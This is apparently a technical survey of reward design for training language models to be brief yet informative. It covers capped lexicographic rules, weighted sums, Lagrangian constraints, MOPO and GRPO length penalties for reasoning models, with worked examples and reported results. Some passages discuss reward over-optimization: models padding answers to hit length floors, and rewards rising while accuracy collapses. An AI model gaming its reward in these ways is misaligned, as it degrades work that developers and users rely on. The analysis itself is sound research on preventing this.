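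In the group of three summaries, the best accuracy is 0.76, so with a slack of 0.10, a summary needs at least 0.66 to qualify. B and C do, and B wins because it is shorter. The preferences don't form a circle, since every summary in the group has to reach the same level. But the choice between A and B depends on whether C is in the group. Without C, the best accuracy is 0.68, so A also qualifies and wins. Unlike a fixed cap, the level can also sink from round to round as the model's best summaries get worse.

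### Where a cap leads

A cap also sets a minimum, because any summary that reaches it beats any summary that doesn't. Under Anyscale's rule, a 39-word summary with three right answers beats a 40-word summary with five. If the model were given the questions in advance, training would converge on the shortest summaries that answer exactly three of them.

If each fact is again worth the time it takes the reader to read 30 words, the 39-word summary has a net value of 51 words and the 40-word summary 110, so the rule picks the wrong one. The rule can also favour a summary that is too long. It ranks a 200-word summary with three right answers above a 10-word summary with two, although their net values are −110 and 50 words. Both errors occur because the rule puts facts first below the floor and length first above it, however large the difference in the other measure.

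The rule also gives every question equal weight. A summary that answers three minor questions passes even if it leaves out the result of the vote, which may be what most readers wanted to know.

In the rule's defence, summaries sampled from one model for one article seldom have lengths as far apart as 10 and 200 words. Anyscale also has a sound reason for the cap, which is that a summary should not contain everything in the text. Tercan and Prabhu argue for thresholds more generally, because weighting objectives against each other takes considerable knowledge of the subject, especially when their units are as different as money, time and carbon emissions. A developer may find it much easier to ask for three of five main points than to decide how many words each fact is worth. But the developer has to choose the floor well, since the rule does not reward information above it.

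### Five questions are a noisy test

In practice, the model doesn't know the questions when it writes. If a summary has a chance p of answering each question, and the questions are independent, its chance of getting at least three right is

$$P(c \ge 3) = \sum_{j=3}^{5}\binom{5}{j}\,p^{\,j}(1-p)^{5-j}$$

| Chance per question | Chance of at least three right |
|---|---|
| 20% | 6% |
| 40% | 32% |
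| 50% | 50% |
| 60% | 68% |
| 80% | 94% |

The first row is for pure guessing among Anyscale's five answer choices. An empty page would pass 6% of the time if the judge always guessed instead of replying "Unsure".

A summary that covers 60% of what the judge might ask fails almost a third of the time, so the model can pass more often by including more than the minimum. This may be why two of the three final summaries that Anyscale published answered more than three questions. Increasing coverage from 60% to 80% raises the pass rate by 26 percentage points, but going beyond 80% adds little.

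But DPO learns from comparisons, and in these the noise favours shorter summaries. Suppose a short summary has a 50% chance of getting each question right and a longer one has an 80% chance. Half the time, the short summary gets at least three right and wins, even if the longer one gets all five. It also wins a few ties below three, which brings its win rate to 52%. Against a longer summary with a 60% chance per question, its win rate is 61%. The short summary wins more often than it loses in both cases, even though its expected score is below the three correct answers in five that the developer asked for.

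Noise also weakens the guarantee against circles. The proof applies to the scores that the judge recorded for one article, but the model learns from thousands of articles. For example, three styles of summary, from shortest to longest, might have chances per question of 40%, 50% and 80%. The shortest style then beats the middle one in 54% of comparisons, and the middle one beats the longest in 52%, but the longest beats the shortest in 66%. These majorities form a circle even though the preferences within each article do not, just as majorities in an election can form a circle when every voter has a consistent ranking. The style that DPO then favours depends partly on how often each pair occurs in the data.

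More questions would help. With 15 questions and a proportional floor of nine, a summary with a 50% chance per question passes only 30% of the time, while one with an 80% chance passes 98% of the time. The shorter summary would then win 31% of their comparisons instead of 52%. However, the judge would have to write and answer three times as many questions, and many news stories don't contain 15 important points.

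All these figures assume that the answers are independent. Real questions overlap, since one sentence about the deficit may answer two of them, and this makes the test noisier. But using the same questions for both summaries removes some of the random variation from the comparison.

### The size of a difference

Preference labels don't record the size of a difference, so many labels under a capped rule may reflect a length difference of a word or two that no reader would notice. A developer can leave out such pairs, much as Liu and colleagues required a minimum gap in score.

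*Direct Preference Optimization with an Offset* (2024) proposes to use the size of the difference instead. The modified loss subtracts an offset Δ from the margin between the implicit rewards:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma(\hat r_w - \hat r_l - \Delta)$$

The offset is larger when the chosen output is much better than the rejected one. A larger offset means the model has to push their probabilities further apart to reach the same loss. With an offset of zero, the method is ordinary DPO. In a summarisation experiment, the offsets came from people's graded ratings of the summaries. On average, the resulting models' summaries beat human-written ones more often than summaries from models trained with ordinary DPO did. Across all the tasks in the paper, the advantage was largest when there were few preference pairs.

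A developer could use offsets with Anyscale's rule by basing them on the single score S, but the size of each offset would then depend on M. With M at 100, one more right answer counts as much as 100 fewer words, and with M at 1,000, as much as 1,000 fewer. Both values rank every pair of summaries identically, so the rule gives no basis for choosing between them, and the developer has to decide how many words a right answer should count for.

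## Rules that add, divide, multiply or constrain the two measures

A developer who can say how many words a fact is worth may combine the two measures in a formula instead of ranking them. Suppose a document contains five equally important facts, and stating them takes 4, 6, 8, 10 and 12 words. The shortest summary with a given number of facts uses the cheapest ones, so only six summaries are worth considering:

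| Facts | Words | Facts − 0.05 × words | Facts − 0.11 × words | Facts − 0.3 × words | Facts per word |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | **0** | undefined |
| 1 | 4 | 0.80 | 0.56 | −0.2 | **0.25** |
| 2 | 10 | 1.50 | 0.90 | −1.0 | 0.20 |
| 3 | 18 | 2.10 | **1.02** | −2.4 | 0.17 |
| 4 | 28 | 2.60 | 0.92 | −4.4 | 0.14 |
| 5 | 40 | **3.00** | 0.60 | −7.0 | 0.13 |

### Weighted sums

A weighted sum starts with the number of facts and subtracts a fixed weight w for every word. Adding a fact raises the score if the fact takes fewer than 1/w words. When w is 0.05, the limit is 20 words and the best summary has all five facts. When w is 0.11, the limit is about nine words and the best summary has three facts. When w is 0.3, the limit is about three words, which is too few for any of the facts, so the best summary is empty.

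If every fact takes twice as many words, a weight of 0.11 keeps only the shortest fact, which now takes eight words. A rule that requires three facts keeps three in both documents, so the summary grows from 18 words to 36. A fixed weight applies the same penalty per word to every document, so a weight of 0.11 suits some documents but would produce an empty summary for one in which every fact took ten words or more.

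Leaving out facts that take many words to state can be right. A weight of 1/30 is exactly right for the reader of the budget story, who thought a fact was worth reading 30 words for, and it keeps all five facts in both documents. But developers seldom know how many words a fact is worth to a reader. According to Dhillon, Shi and colleagues (2024) in *L3Ms*, developers usually find weights by trying several combinations, checking, for example, whether the summaries stay under 100 words, and adjusting.

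Penalising a summary's length as a share of its source's length would help with the doubled document if its source were also twice as long. But padding in a source would then lower the penalty on each word of the summary, although the facts would be no more valuable.

Some summaries never score highest, whatever the weight on length. Suppose the options are an empty page, two facts in 20 words and five facts in 40 words. The 20-word summary scores higher than the empty page only if the weight is below 0.1, but at any weight below 0.15 it scores lower than the 40-word summary. A rule that picks the shortest summary with at least two facts would choose the 20-word one.

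### Ratios and products

Dividing facts by words favours summaries that leave out longer facts, although it seems to avoid the choice of a weight. In the example, the summary with only the four-word fact has the highest ratio. The same would happen with other numbers. A summary's ratio is an average of its facts' ratios, weighted by their length, so adding a fact that is longer than the summary's average always lowers it.

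The ratio also magnifies the judge's mistakes on short summaries. If the judge wrongly credits a summary with one extra fact, the score rises by 0.25 for a four-word summary and by 0.025 for a 40-word summary. Training that reinforces the highest scores in a group would therefore favour short summaries that the judge had overrated.

A developer can add a constant to the word count to represent the effort of opening a summary. With a constant of ten words, three facts in 18 words give the best ratio, 3/(18 + 10) = 3/28. The constant is a setting, much like a weight. If the facts take twice as many words, two facts give the best ratio with the same constant.

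A product rule multiplies an information score by a brevity score. Here the information score is the share of the five facts that a summary includes, and the brevity score is the unused share of a 50-word limit. The summary with three facts then scores 0.6 × 0.64 = 0.38, ahead of 0.35 for four facts and 0.32 for two. The geometric mean is the square root of this product, so it ranks the summaries in the same order. Fireworks combined recall and fluency this way in its last reward.

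Multiplication gives a text with no facts a score of zero, however brief it is. It gives much less protection to later facts, because a second fact doubles the information score but a fifth raises it by only 25%. If the limit is 42 words instead of 50, the four-word summary with one fact scores 0.18 and the 40-word summary with all five scores 0.05. The result also depends on how the developer defines brevity. If brevity is one divided by the number of words, the product is again the ratio of information to length.

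### Constraints and the Lagrangian

With a constraint, the developer states how much information the summaries must contain, and training looks for the shortest ones that contain it. Let I(y) be the number of facts in summary y and b the required average. The problem is to minimise the average length E[|y|] while keeping E[I(y)] at b or above. The standard method is to combine the two in a single expression, the Lagrangian:

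$$\mathcal{L}(\pi,\lambda) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\big[|y|\big] + \lambda\,\big(b - \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[I(y)]\big), \qquad \lambda \ge 0$$

Training adjusts the model π to make this expression small and the multiplier λ to make it large. For a fixed λ, the model minimises words minus λ times facts, which is the same as using a weighted sum with w = 1/λ. The multiplier is therefore the number of words that a fact may cost. After each round, the program updates it:

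$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\; \lambda + \eta\,(b - \bar I)\big)$$

where Ī is the average number of facts in the latest summaries and η is a step size. If the summaries have too few facts, each fact becomes worth more words.

For the original document, with b = 3, η = 1 and λ starting at 2.5, the best summary is at first empty. It is three facts short, so λ rises to 5.5 and the best summary gains the four-word fact. Two more updates bring λ to 7.5 and then 8.5, where the summary has three facts and λ stops changing. If the facts take twice as many words, λ continues to 16.5, where the summary again has three facts.

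Work on summarisation has often set a limit on length instead of a floor on information, which guarantees brevity but lets the amount of information vary. *Unsupervised Extractive Summarization with Learnable Length Control Strategies* (2023) treats choosing sentences within a word budget as a knapsack problem, the task of fitting the most valuable items into a bag of limited size. A budget of 20 words leaves room for three facts from the original document and two from the doubled one. *Controllable Text Summarization* (2023), a survey, describes a training method from 2019 that on average produced a fifth as many over-length summaries as other methods.

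### Documents that fail while the average passes

The constraint above applies to the average over all documents, so extra facts in one summary can make up for missing facts in another. Suppose half the documents are like the original and half like the doubled one. Three facts in each summary take 18 + 36 = 54 words. But the shortest pair of summaries averaging three facts has 48 words, with five facts in the first and one in the second, or four and two. In both cases the second summary falls below the floor of three facts.

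For the document with only three sensible summaries, a model could average two facts by writing the full 40-word version 40% of the time and nothing the other 60%. That takes 16 words on average, four fewer than always writing the summary with two facts. A constraint on the average can therefore reward a model for writing nothing most of the time.

Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*, describe the same problem in training models to avoid harmful answers. Their cost score is positive for an unsafe answer. If one answer scores −10 and another +5, the average is −2.5, so the model satisfies the constraint on average cost even though the second answer is unsafe. They started with a model whose average cost was already below the limit, although nearly half its answers were unsafe. Further training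 under the average constraint made it no safer, whereas penalising each unsafe answer separately reduced the number of unsafe answers.

The equivalent for summaries is to penalise each fact short of three by λ and give no reward for facts beyond three. The model then minimises the number of words plus λ max(0, 3 − I(y)). This gives the same ranking as Anyscale's rule in its single-score form, with λ in place of M. With λ above 16, the summaries of both documents keep three facts, because the third fact in the doubled document takes 16 words.

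A floor for every document is a problem when some documents don't contain three facts. If λ keeps rising as long as any summary falls short, it never settles. Dhillon and colleagues consider such constraints hard to satisfy in practice. They also describe a milder version, in which a minimum share of outputs, such as 95%, must reach the floor. Extra facts in one summary still can't make up for a shortfall in another, but the 5% allowed to fall short could all come from the same difficult kind of document.

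### MOPO and length ranges

*Multi-Objective Preference Optimization* (Agnihotri, Jain and colleagues, 2026) introduces MOPO, a method that adds constraints to training on preference pairs. Training maximises the probability that the model's output beats a comparison output on a primary measure, minus the usual penalty for drift. On each secondary measure, the corresponding probability must stay above a floor. Because estimates from a limited set of pairs contain errors, MOPO applies the floor to a deliberately pessimistic estimate of that probability.

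In one experiment, Agnihotri and colleagues trained Zephyr, a 7-billion-parameter model, to give helpful answers between a minimum and a maximum length in tokens. They report that the mean length fell inside the range in every case and that helpfulness improved. Individual answers could still have fallen outside the range, since a mean of 50 tokens can come from answers of 10 and 90. A model can also reach the minimum length by padding its answer without adding information.

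A length range doesn't require the shortest sufficient answer either. Dhillon and colleagues trained one model to give short answers and another to give long ones. When asked who discovered the law of universal gravitation, the first model used 17 words and the second used 45, although Newton's name would have been enough.

MOPO also did well against weighted sums. In one test on Reddit summaries, two reward models scored the outputs, one for avoiding invented details and the other for faithfulness to the post. Zephyr scored 0.60 and 0.55 with MOPO, but less than 0.45 on each with MODPO, a version of DPO that uses a weighted sum. MOPO beat MODPO on both scores for all five models tested, and also when a human preference score replaced the first score. On that second pair of scores, however, another method, PARM, did slightly better than MOPO with Zephyr.

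In MOPO's solution, the model still maximises a weighted sum of preferences, using multipliers found during training as the weights. These results therefore don't show that constraints avoid the need for weights. MOPO also replaces the reference model every 500 steps with a recent version of the trained model, which could account for part of the gain.

At the same intervals, MOPO resets each floor to 99.95% of the level the model recently reached, so the floor could fall by about 1% over the 10,000 training steps. With this rule, the developer does not have to choose a level, but the floor depends on what the model can do rather than what a reader needs.

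Agnihotri and colleagues also tested DPO on only the pairs where both measures favour the same output. This generally did worse than MOPO, and they point out that it discards every pair with a trade-off. If the two measures were brevity and information, a model could learn from the remaining pairs to remove padding, but not to judge when a fact justifies a longer output.

Studies also disagree on the best way to enforce a constraint. Dhillon and colleagues use a logarithmic barrier, a penalty that rises steeply as the model approaches the floor. They found that it preserved performance on the main task better than updating multipliers did, and that the multiplier method was very sensitive to the learning rate. Agnihotri and colleagues tried both and preferred the multipliers, although the barrier did better on Reddit summaries with one of their five models.

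### Stopping before a measure becomes harmful

Constraints can also stop training from pushing a measure too far. *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF* (Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues, 2023) tested this by training GPT-2 to write the next line of an everyday conversation. One reward measured how closely the wording matched a human reply, and the other measured whether the two replies had the same intent, such as asking a question. The researchers used an average of other automatic scores for wording and variety as a proxy for true quality.

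Moskovitz and colleagues found that when they trained on either reward alone, quality rose and then fell. They call the reward value at which quality starts to fall the proxy point. They then estimated the best combination of values for the two rewards, which differed from the two separate proxy points because the rewards are correlated. Using this combination as the target gave better results.

Their most successful method keeps the model as close as possible to its starting version while holding both rewards at their targets. A reward's multiplier can become negative, so training pushes the reward back down after it overshoots. This method produced better quality than PPO with fixed weights, although the team allowed each method ten preliminary runs to find its settings. It was also more stable when training ran three times as long. A second version, which allowed rewards to exceed their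 targets, did slightly worse by the end.

The targets had to be fairly accurate. Setting them 10% too low made quality rise faster at first but level off sooner, while setting them 10% too high pushed the rewards past the point where they were useful and lowered quality. For a summariser, the proxy point for brevity would be the length below which further cuts harm the reader. The team acknowledges that finding it requires some measurement of true quality. They reduced the work by searching for the targets during a single run, but they tested only one small model with two rewards.

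Later work has focused on how the multipliers behave. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) uses the method as a baseline, with a reward model based on a language model. It limits the multipliers with a simple cut-off instead of the smooth function that Moskovitz and colleagues used, because the smooth function kept the multipliers high for too long after the model had met its constraints.

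A harder problem is that the usual theory guarantees a good result only for the average over the course of training, not for the final model. The mixture of original and doubled documents shows why. With λ just below 12, the best summaries have four facts for one kind of document and one for the other, an average of 2.5. With λ just above 12, they have five and two, an average of 3.5. If the floor is three, λ can keep swinging around 12, and the result depends on when training stops. A real model changes its probabilities gradually, which makes the swings smaller.

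*Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) objects that averaging a large model's parameters over training isn't possible, and uses a fixed penalty that applies only while the average cost exceeds its limit. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) claims a convergence guarantee for the final model. In reinforcement learning more generally, *CSPO* (2026) attributes overshooting and swings to methods that ignore how steeply a constraint changes, and uses that steepness to adjust how strongly it enforces the constraint.

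Other methods avoid updating the model and multiplier together, an approach that *Stepwise Alignment for Constrained Language Model Policy Optimization* (2024) describes as more complex and less stable than ordinary training. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) leaves the model unchanged and makes the trade-off as the model generates text. It also describes later methods that replace the constraint on average cost with a high-confidence guarantee or a condition on the whole distribution of costs. Most of this work concerns harmful answers, and these papers do not test whether the improvements carry over to brevity.

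### The case for weighted sums

One advantage of a fixed weight, given these complications, is that it takes the size of differences into account. Suppose the original document has a sixth fact that takes only one word, such as the day of a vote. At a weight of 0.11, the best summary adds this fact and has four facts in 19 words. Under a rule that requires at least three facts and gives no credit for more, the best summary replaces the eight-word fact with the new one and has three facts in 11 words.

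A weighted sum is also smooth, which makes it less sensitive to a noisy judge. Under Anyscale's rule, a short summary with a 50% chance of answering each of five questions beat a longer one with an 80% chance in 52% of comparisons. Suppose the longer summary has 20 more words and the weighted sum subtracts 0.03 per word, for a total penalty of 0.6 of a right answer. The longer summary wins whenever it answers at least one more question, which happens 76% of the time.

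A weighted sum needs no threshold, so it still rewards improvement when every summary is poor or every summary is good. The developer has to choose a weight instead, and the five-fact example shows how much the result depends on that choice. A weighted sum works well if the documents are similar and the developer has a reasonable estimate of what a fact is worth. If the number of words needed to state a fact varies widely between documents, a floor for each document is safer.

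The table compares these rules with those that rank the measures. A circle here means that summaries of one document, with fixed scores, have no consistent order. For example, summary A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A.

| Rule | Circles | Developer sets | Protection against information loss | Effect of errors in the information score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict lexicographic order | No | Nothing | Complete, but texts grow long | Any error can decide a comparison |
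| Gate | No | Floor | Down to the floor, but all failures tie | Large near the floor |
| Capped lexicographic rule | No | Cap | Up to the cap | Large below and near the cap |
| Tolerance rule | Yes | Margin | Weak, since small losses can add up | Large near the margin |
| Weighted sum | No | Weight | None if facts take too many words | In proportion to the error |
| Ratio | No | Nothing | One cheap fact is enough | Largest in short texts |
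| Product | No | Brevity score | Only against losing everything | Larger in shorter texts |
| Average constraint | No, while λ is fixed | Average floor, step size | Only on average | Random errors mostly cancel, bias shifts the floor |
| Constraint on each document | No, while λ is fixed | Floor, step size | Down to the floor, if λ is high enough | Large below and near the floor |

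## Length penalties in the training of reasoning models

Reasoning models write a chain of thought, the working that comes before an answer, and it can be very long. In *Stable Reinforcement Learning for Efficient Reasoning*, Dai, Liu and Si (2025) found that Qwen3-8B averaged 2,370 tokens per problem on GSM8K, a set of school word problems, and 15,326 on AIME. Long chains slow down training because the model has to write many attempts at every problem.

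Much of the reasoning these models write is padding. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Learn to Reason Efficiently with Adaptive Length-based Reward Shaping*, show a small model that keeps rechecking its answer to "1+1=?". Yi, Wang and Li (2025), in *ShorterBetter*, found that wrong answers were longer on average than right answers to the same problem. They drew ten answers to each of 150 mathematics problems from two small models, and the average difference was 5,541 tokens for one model and 5,910 for the other.

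In mathematics and programming, a program can check the final answer, so correctness can replace information content as the second measure, and nobody has to write questions or key facts. Correctness is also easier to rank ahead of brevity because it has only two values. Many outputs therefore tie on correctness, and the shorter one is preferred. However, the program doesn't check whether the working supports the answer.

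According to *Self-Compression of Chain-of-Thought via Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the reward in this kind of training usually has the form

$$R(x,y) = R_{\mathrm{acc}}(x,y) - \alpha f(|y|)$$

where R_acc rewards a correct answer, α is the strength of the penalty and f usually measures an answer's length relative to the others in its group.

The simplest length penalty subtracts a fixed amount from the reward for each token. *Selective Latent Thinking* (2026) reports a GRPO run in which Llama-3.2-1B received 1 for a right answer and lost 0.005 per token, so the penalty for 200 tokens cancelled the reward for a right answer. The table gives results on GSM8K and on MultiArith, a set of easier word problems. The rewards are calculated from the accuracy and length.

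| | Start | Step 30 | Step 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K: accuracy | 53.9% | 41.6% | 35.6% |
| GSM8K: length in tokens | 78.4 | 48.2 | 29.4 |
| GSM8K: average reward | 0.15 | 0.18 | 0.21 |
| MultiArith: accuracy | 97.8% | 92.2% | 83.9% |
| MultiArith: length in tokens | 41.3 | 27.7 | 17.7 |
| MultiArith: average reward | 0.77 | 0.78 | 0.75 |

On GSM8K the model lost a third of its accuracy while the average reward rose, because saving 49 tokens added more reward than the lost right answers took away. A KL term with a weight of 0.04 did not prevent this. On MultiArith the reward ended lower than it began, so training had shortened these answers further than its own reward justified. These results come from a single run of a baseline in a paper that proposes a different method, and the reward on the training problems may have behaved differently. But the way GRPO scores groups is a reason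 to expect such overshooting.

### What group scoring does to a small penalty

Suppose a model writes four answers to a hard problem, of 100, 200, 300 and 400 tokens, and all four are wrong. With a penalty of λ per token, their average reward is −250λ and the standard deviation is about 112λ. The advantage of an answer with ℓ tokens is therefore

$$A = \frac{-\lambda\ell + 250\lambda}{112\lambda} = \frac{250-\ell}{112}$$

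λ cancels out, as it did for the news summaries, so the advantages are +1.34, +0.45, −0.45 and −1.34 however small λ is. (Training code often adds a tiny constant to the standard deviation, which shrinks the advantages when the penalty is extremely small but has little effect when it is of ordinary size.) Training therefore strongly reinforces the shortest wrong answer, even though the group contains no information about how to solve the problem.

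If some answers are right, the size of the penalty matters. The table compares this group with one in which the two longer answers are right.

| Group | Answer | Advantage with λ = 0.001 | Advantage with λ = 0.0001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All wrong | 100 tokens | +1.34 | +1.34 |
| All wrong | 400 tokens | −1.34 | −1.34 |
| Two right | 300 tokens, right | +1.12 | +1.01 |
| Two right | 400 tokens, right | +0.87 | +0.99 |
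| Two right | 100 tokens, wrong | −0.87 | −0.99 |
| Two right | 200 tokens, wrong | −1.12 | −1.01 |

In a mixed group, which contains both right and wrong answers, the gap between their rewards makes up most of the standard deviation, so a small length penalty has a small effect. A developer who divides the penalty by ten to protect accuracy therefore weakens its effect in mixed groups but changes nothing in the others.

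Groups whose answers are all right or all wrong are common. If a model solves a problem one time in ten, all eight answers in a group will be wrong 43% of the time. Niu, He and colleagues (2026) found in *From Absolute to Relative* that the share of groups with both right and wrong answers fell below 40% in the later stages of training. When the reward depends only on correctness, the other groups have no effect on training. With a length penalty, every one of them trains the model to write less. If shorter attempts then solve fewer hard problems, more groups will be all wrong, which adds to the pressure to write less.

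An experiment by Yi and colleagues comes close to isolating this effect. Their reward is

$$r(y) = \alpha\cdot\mathbb{1}[y\ \text{is right}] - \beta\,\big|\,|y| - \ell^*\,\big|$$

where ℓ\* is the length of the shortest right answer in the group. If no answer is right, ℓ\* is the group's average length. For the four wrong answers, this target is 250 tokens and the advantages are −1, +1, +1 and −1, so training favours the middle lengths and pushes neither up nor down.

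Yi and colleagues then changed only the target in all-wrong groups, setting it to the shortest answer, which brings back the advantages from +1.34 to −1.34. They still rewarded right answers, but training of their 7-billion-parameter model collapsed within 100 steps. Less surprisingly, it also collapsed within 100 steps when they removed the reward for correctness and always used the shortest answer as the target. When they removed that reward but kept the original target, accuracy fluctuated sharply, yet training continued to work, since the target still depended on which answers were right.

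With the full reward, the 7-billion-parameter model's answers became about 62% shorter, both on mathematics and on other subjects. Accuracy rose by an average of 7.1 points in mathematics and fell by 0.5 elsewhere. On HumanEval, a programming test, it fell from 85.4% to 79.9%. Part of the gain in mathematics could come from the starting model reaching the token limit before it finished some answers. On AIME, Yi and colleagues report a rise from 36.7% to 53.3%, with one attempt per problem and a limit of 16,000 tokens. Liu, Zhou and colleagues measured 53.1% for the same starting model on AIME 2024, with 16 attempts and twice the token limit, though the two sets of problems may differ.

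### Ranking right answers above wrong ones is not enough

In the reward of Yi and colleagues, a right answer can still lose to a wrong one. With α at 2 and β at 0.001, a right answer that is 3,000 tokens longer than the target scores −1, while a wrong one of exactly the target length scores 0. A developer can rule this out. The reward for Kimi k1.5, a reasoning model from 2025, starts from

$$v = 0.5 - \frac{\ell - \ell_{\min}}{\ell_{\max} - \ell_{\min}}$$

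where ℓ_min and ℓ_max are the shortest and longest lengths in the group. A right answer receives v in addition to its reward for being right. A wrong one receives v if it is negative, and otherwise 0. If being right earns 1, every right answer gets at least 0.5 and no wrong one gets more than 0.

Correct answers therefore rank above wrong ones, but when every answer in a group is wrong, the reward still favours shorter answers. The four wrong answers in the example get rewards of 0, 0, −0.17 and −0.5, which makes their advantages +0.82, +0.82, 0 and −1.63. Yuan, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Shorten After You're Right*, used this reward from the start of training on logic puzzles. The outputs quickly became very short, and accuracy became unstable. Yuan and colleagues note that Kimi's developers had applied the length reward only in a later stage, because using it early can harm training.

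One fix is to reward brevity only in right answers. Groups with only wrong answers then have no effect on length. In groups with only right answers, length alone still determines the advantages, which range from +1.34 to −1.34 as before. This can do harm even though every answer is right, because an answer can be right by luck and training reinforces the habit that produced it.

Suppose a model answers either in a careful style that is right 95% of the time or in a quick style that is right 80% of the time, and each group contains two answers in each style. The quick style's lead is the average advantage of the two quick answers minus the average advantage of the two careful answers.

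| Outcome | Share of groups | Quick style's lead, no penalty | Quick style's lead, very small penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four right | 58% | 0 | +2.00 |
| One quick answer wrong | 29% | −1.15 | −1.15 |
| Anything else | 13% | −0.02 | −0.02 |
| Average | 100% | −0.34 | +0.82 |

Any length penalty on right answers switches training from favouring the careful style to favouring the style that is wrong four times as often.

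The result depends on how often every answer in a group is right. With 16 answers per group, this happens only 11% of the time, and the careful style stays ahead. On easier problems, where the two styles are right 99% and 95% of the time, it happens in 61% of groups of 16, and the quick style is ahead again. The danger is therefore greatest on easy problems, and Dai and colleagues did observe that chains of thought collapsed rapidly when the training data was too simple.

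Liu, Zhou and colleagues tested a penalty of this kind, which compares the length of each right answer with the average for right answers in its group. Early in training, accuracy on the training problems fell while the total reward rose. Before this training, their 1.5-billion-parameter model scored 83.9% on MATH500, a set of competition problems that is easier than AIME. Afterwards it scored between 74.4% and 78.1%, depending on the strength of the penalty. Its AIME score stayed within about four points of the original 28.9%. This fits the calculation, since the score fell most on the easier test. With a 7-billion-parameter model, however, the score fell more on AIME (5.0 points) than on MATH500 (3.2 points).

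In the same experiment, strengthening the penalty did not reliably shorten answers. As α rose from 0.05 to 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4, the average length went from 2,798 tokens to 3,402, 3,085 and 2,629, so an eightfold increase in the penalty shortened answers by only 6%. Group scoring would explain that. *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs*, by contrast, reports that answers grew smoothly longer as its own penalty became weaker. At the highest setting, the penalty mostly shortened answers and brought little improvement in performance, so the paper uses a third of that strength.

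Dai and colleagues saw the clearest collapse when they applied the length penalty only to correct answers. They trained Qwen3-8B on problems it solved in two to six out of eight attempts.

| Training | Average accuracy on five tests | Accuracy on AIME | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.9% | 74.1% | 100% |
| Reward for correctness only | 82.3% | 72.7% | 98% |
| With length penalty, stopped before the collapse | 81.9% | 71.9% | 55% |
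| With length penalty, full run | 68.5% | 32.1% | 10% |
| GRPO-λ, full run | 83.4% | 74.4% | 53% |

Accuracy began to fall after about 40 steps. By the end, the model still solved 94.6% of GSM8K problems, using 250 tokens per problem, but had lost more than half of its accuracy on AIME. A developer who regularly tested accuracy on hard problems could have avoided this by stopping early, but testing on GSM8K alone would have revealed almost none of the decline.

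Part of the explanation is that shorter answers are more likely to be correct at first. *Implicit Compression Regularization* (2026) tracked the correlation between length and correctness within groups of answers under two length penalties. Early in training, shorter answers were more often right, as in the measurements by Yi and colleagues, but this link weakened as training went on, while the penalties kept favouring shorter answers.

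### Turning the penalty off

GRPO-λ, in the last row of the table, applies the length penalty to only some of the problems. Dai and colleagues rank the groups in each batch by their share of right answers. In the top 20% of groups, the reward for a right answer falls with its length, while in the rest a right answer gets 1 and a wrong answer gets 0, regardless of length. Accuracy held up for 100 steps, with outputs about as long as those from the run that stopped early.

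The top fifth contains the groups most likely to have only correct answers, where length counts most. The calculation above, taken alone, implies that these are the worst groups to choose. The method seems to work because the other four-fifths have no length penalty, so a habit of careless short answers lowers the reward there. Dai and colleagues report that accuracy becomes hard to maintain when the share of groups penalised is too large. Because their rule ranks groups against each other, the best fifth would still receive a length penalty even if the model became worse at every problem. A run of 100 steps can show that the method delays the collapse, but not that it prevents it.

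Training can guard against an overall loss of accuracy by switching the length reward on and off. Yuan and colleagues turn the reward on only when the share of right answers in a batch is within five percentage points of the highest share so far. Early in training, the reward was often off. When they widened the margin until the reward was always on, answers became shorter but less accurate.

This switch compares the model with its own past performance, so a slow decline can't lower the standard. But it treats all problems together, so gains on easy problems could hide losses on hard ones, much as a constraint on the average lets extra facts in one summary make up for missing facts in another.

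### Neutral bands and target lengths

Yuan and colleagues' method, Short-RL, combines the switch with two further conditions. Only correct answers get a length reward, and all correct answers within 200 tokens of the shortest one get the same length reward. If the four answers of 100 to 400 tokens are all correct, the three shortest now have an advantage of +0.58 each, and the longest has −1.73. If all the correct answers are within 200 tokens of each other, the length reward no longer favours shorter ones.

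The penalties discussed so far lack such a stopping point. The band stops training from pushing for ever smaller savings in length, which group scoring would otherwise reward as strongly as large ones. It isn't a minimum length, because it starts at the shortest right answer in the current group and can move down as the model's answers shrink. When Yuan and colleagues set the band to zero, the model wrote the shortest answers of any setting and its accuracy fell. Bands of 100, 200 and 300 tokens gave similar accuracy.

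They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on logic puzzles that involve between two and eight people. Accuracy is the average over all seven sizes.

| Training | Accuracy | Final length in tokens | Average length during training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward for correctness only | 79% | 2,632 | 1,477 |
| Kimi's length reward, in a second stage | 82% | 763 | 1,477 |
| Penalty relative to other right answers | 68% | 843 | 772 |
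| Short-RL | 93% | 535 | 889 |

The average length of answers during training determines much of the cost of a run. A second stage can shorten the finished model's answers, but only after the developer has paid for the long answers of the first stage.

In three mathematics set-ups, Short-RL's average accuracy ranged from 0.1 points below to 1.7 points above that of ordinary training, and its final answers were 20% to 45% shorter. The 14-point gain on the puzzles is therefore exceptional, and may be due as much to those puzzles as to the method. When the conditions were added one at a time, each addition improved the training curves. The restriction to right answers prevented the worst of the collapse, and the full combination reached the highest accuracy.

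A fixed target length gives a firmer stopping point for shortening than a moving band does. In LASER, the version by Liu, Zhou and colleagues, a right answer earns a bonus of 0.5 if it is no longer than the target, and a wrong answer never earns the bonus. If two of four right answers are within a target of 250 tokens, those two get an advantage of +1 and the other two get −1. Once all four are within the target, length stops affecting the reward. Right answers over the target still score well above wrong ones, whereas a simple cut-off treats any answer over the limit as wrong.

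An extended version, LASER-D, sets separate targets for easy, medium and hard problems and updates them during training. It sorts problems by how many of eight answers are correct, then picks the shortest target expected to allow at least one complete, correct answer. The formula requires only a sixth of current answers to easy problems to fit within the target, but requires all answers to hard problems to fit. The target for hard problems therefore stayed close to the maximum of 16,384 tokens, which amounts to no length penalty. The developer sets a minimum below which targets cannot fall.

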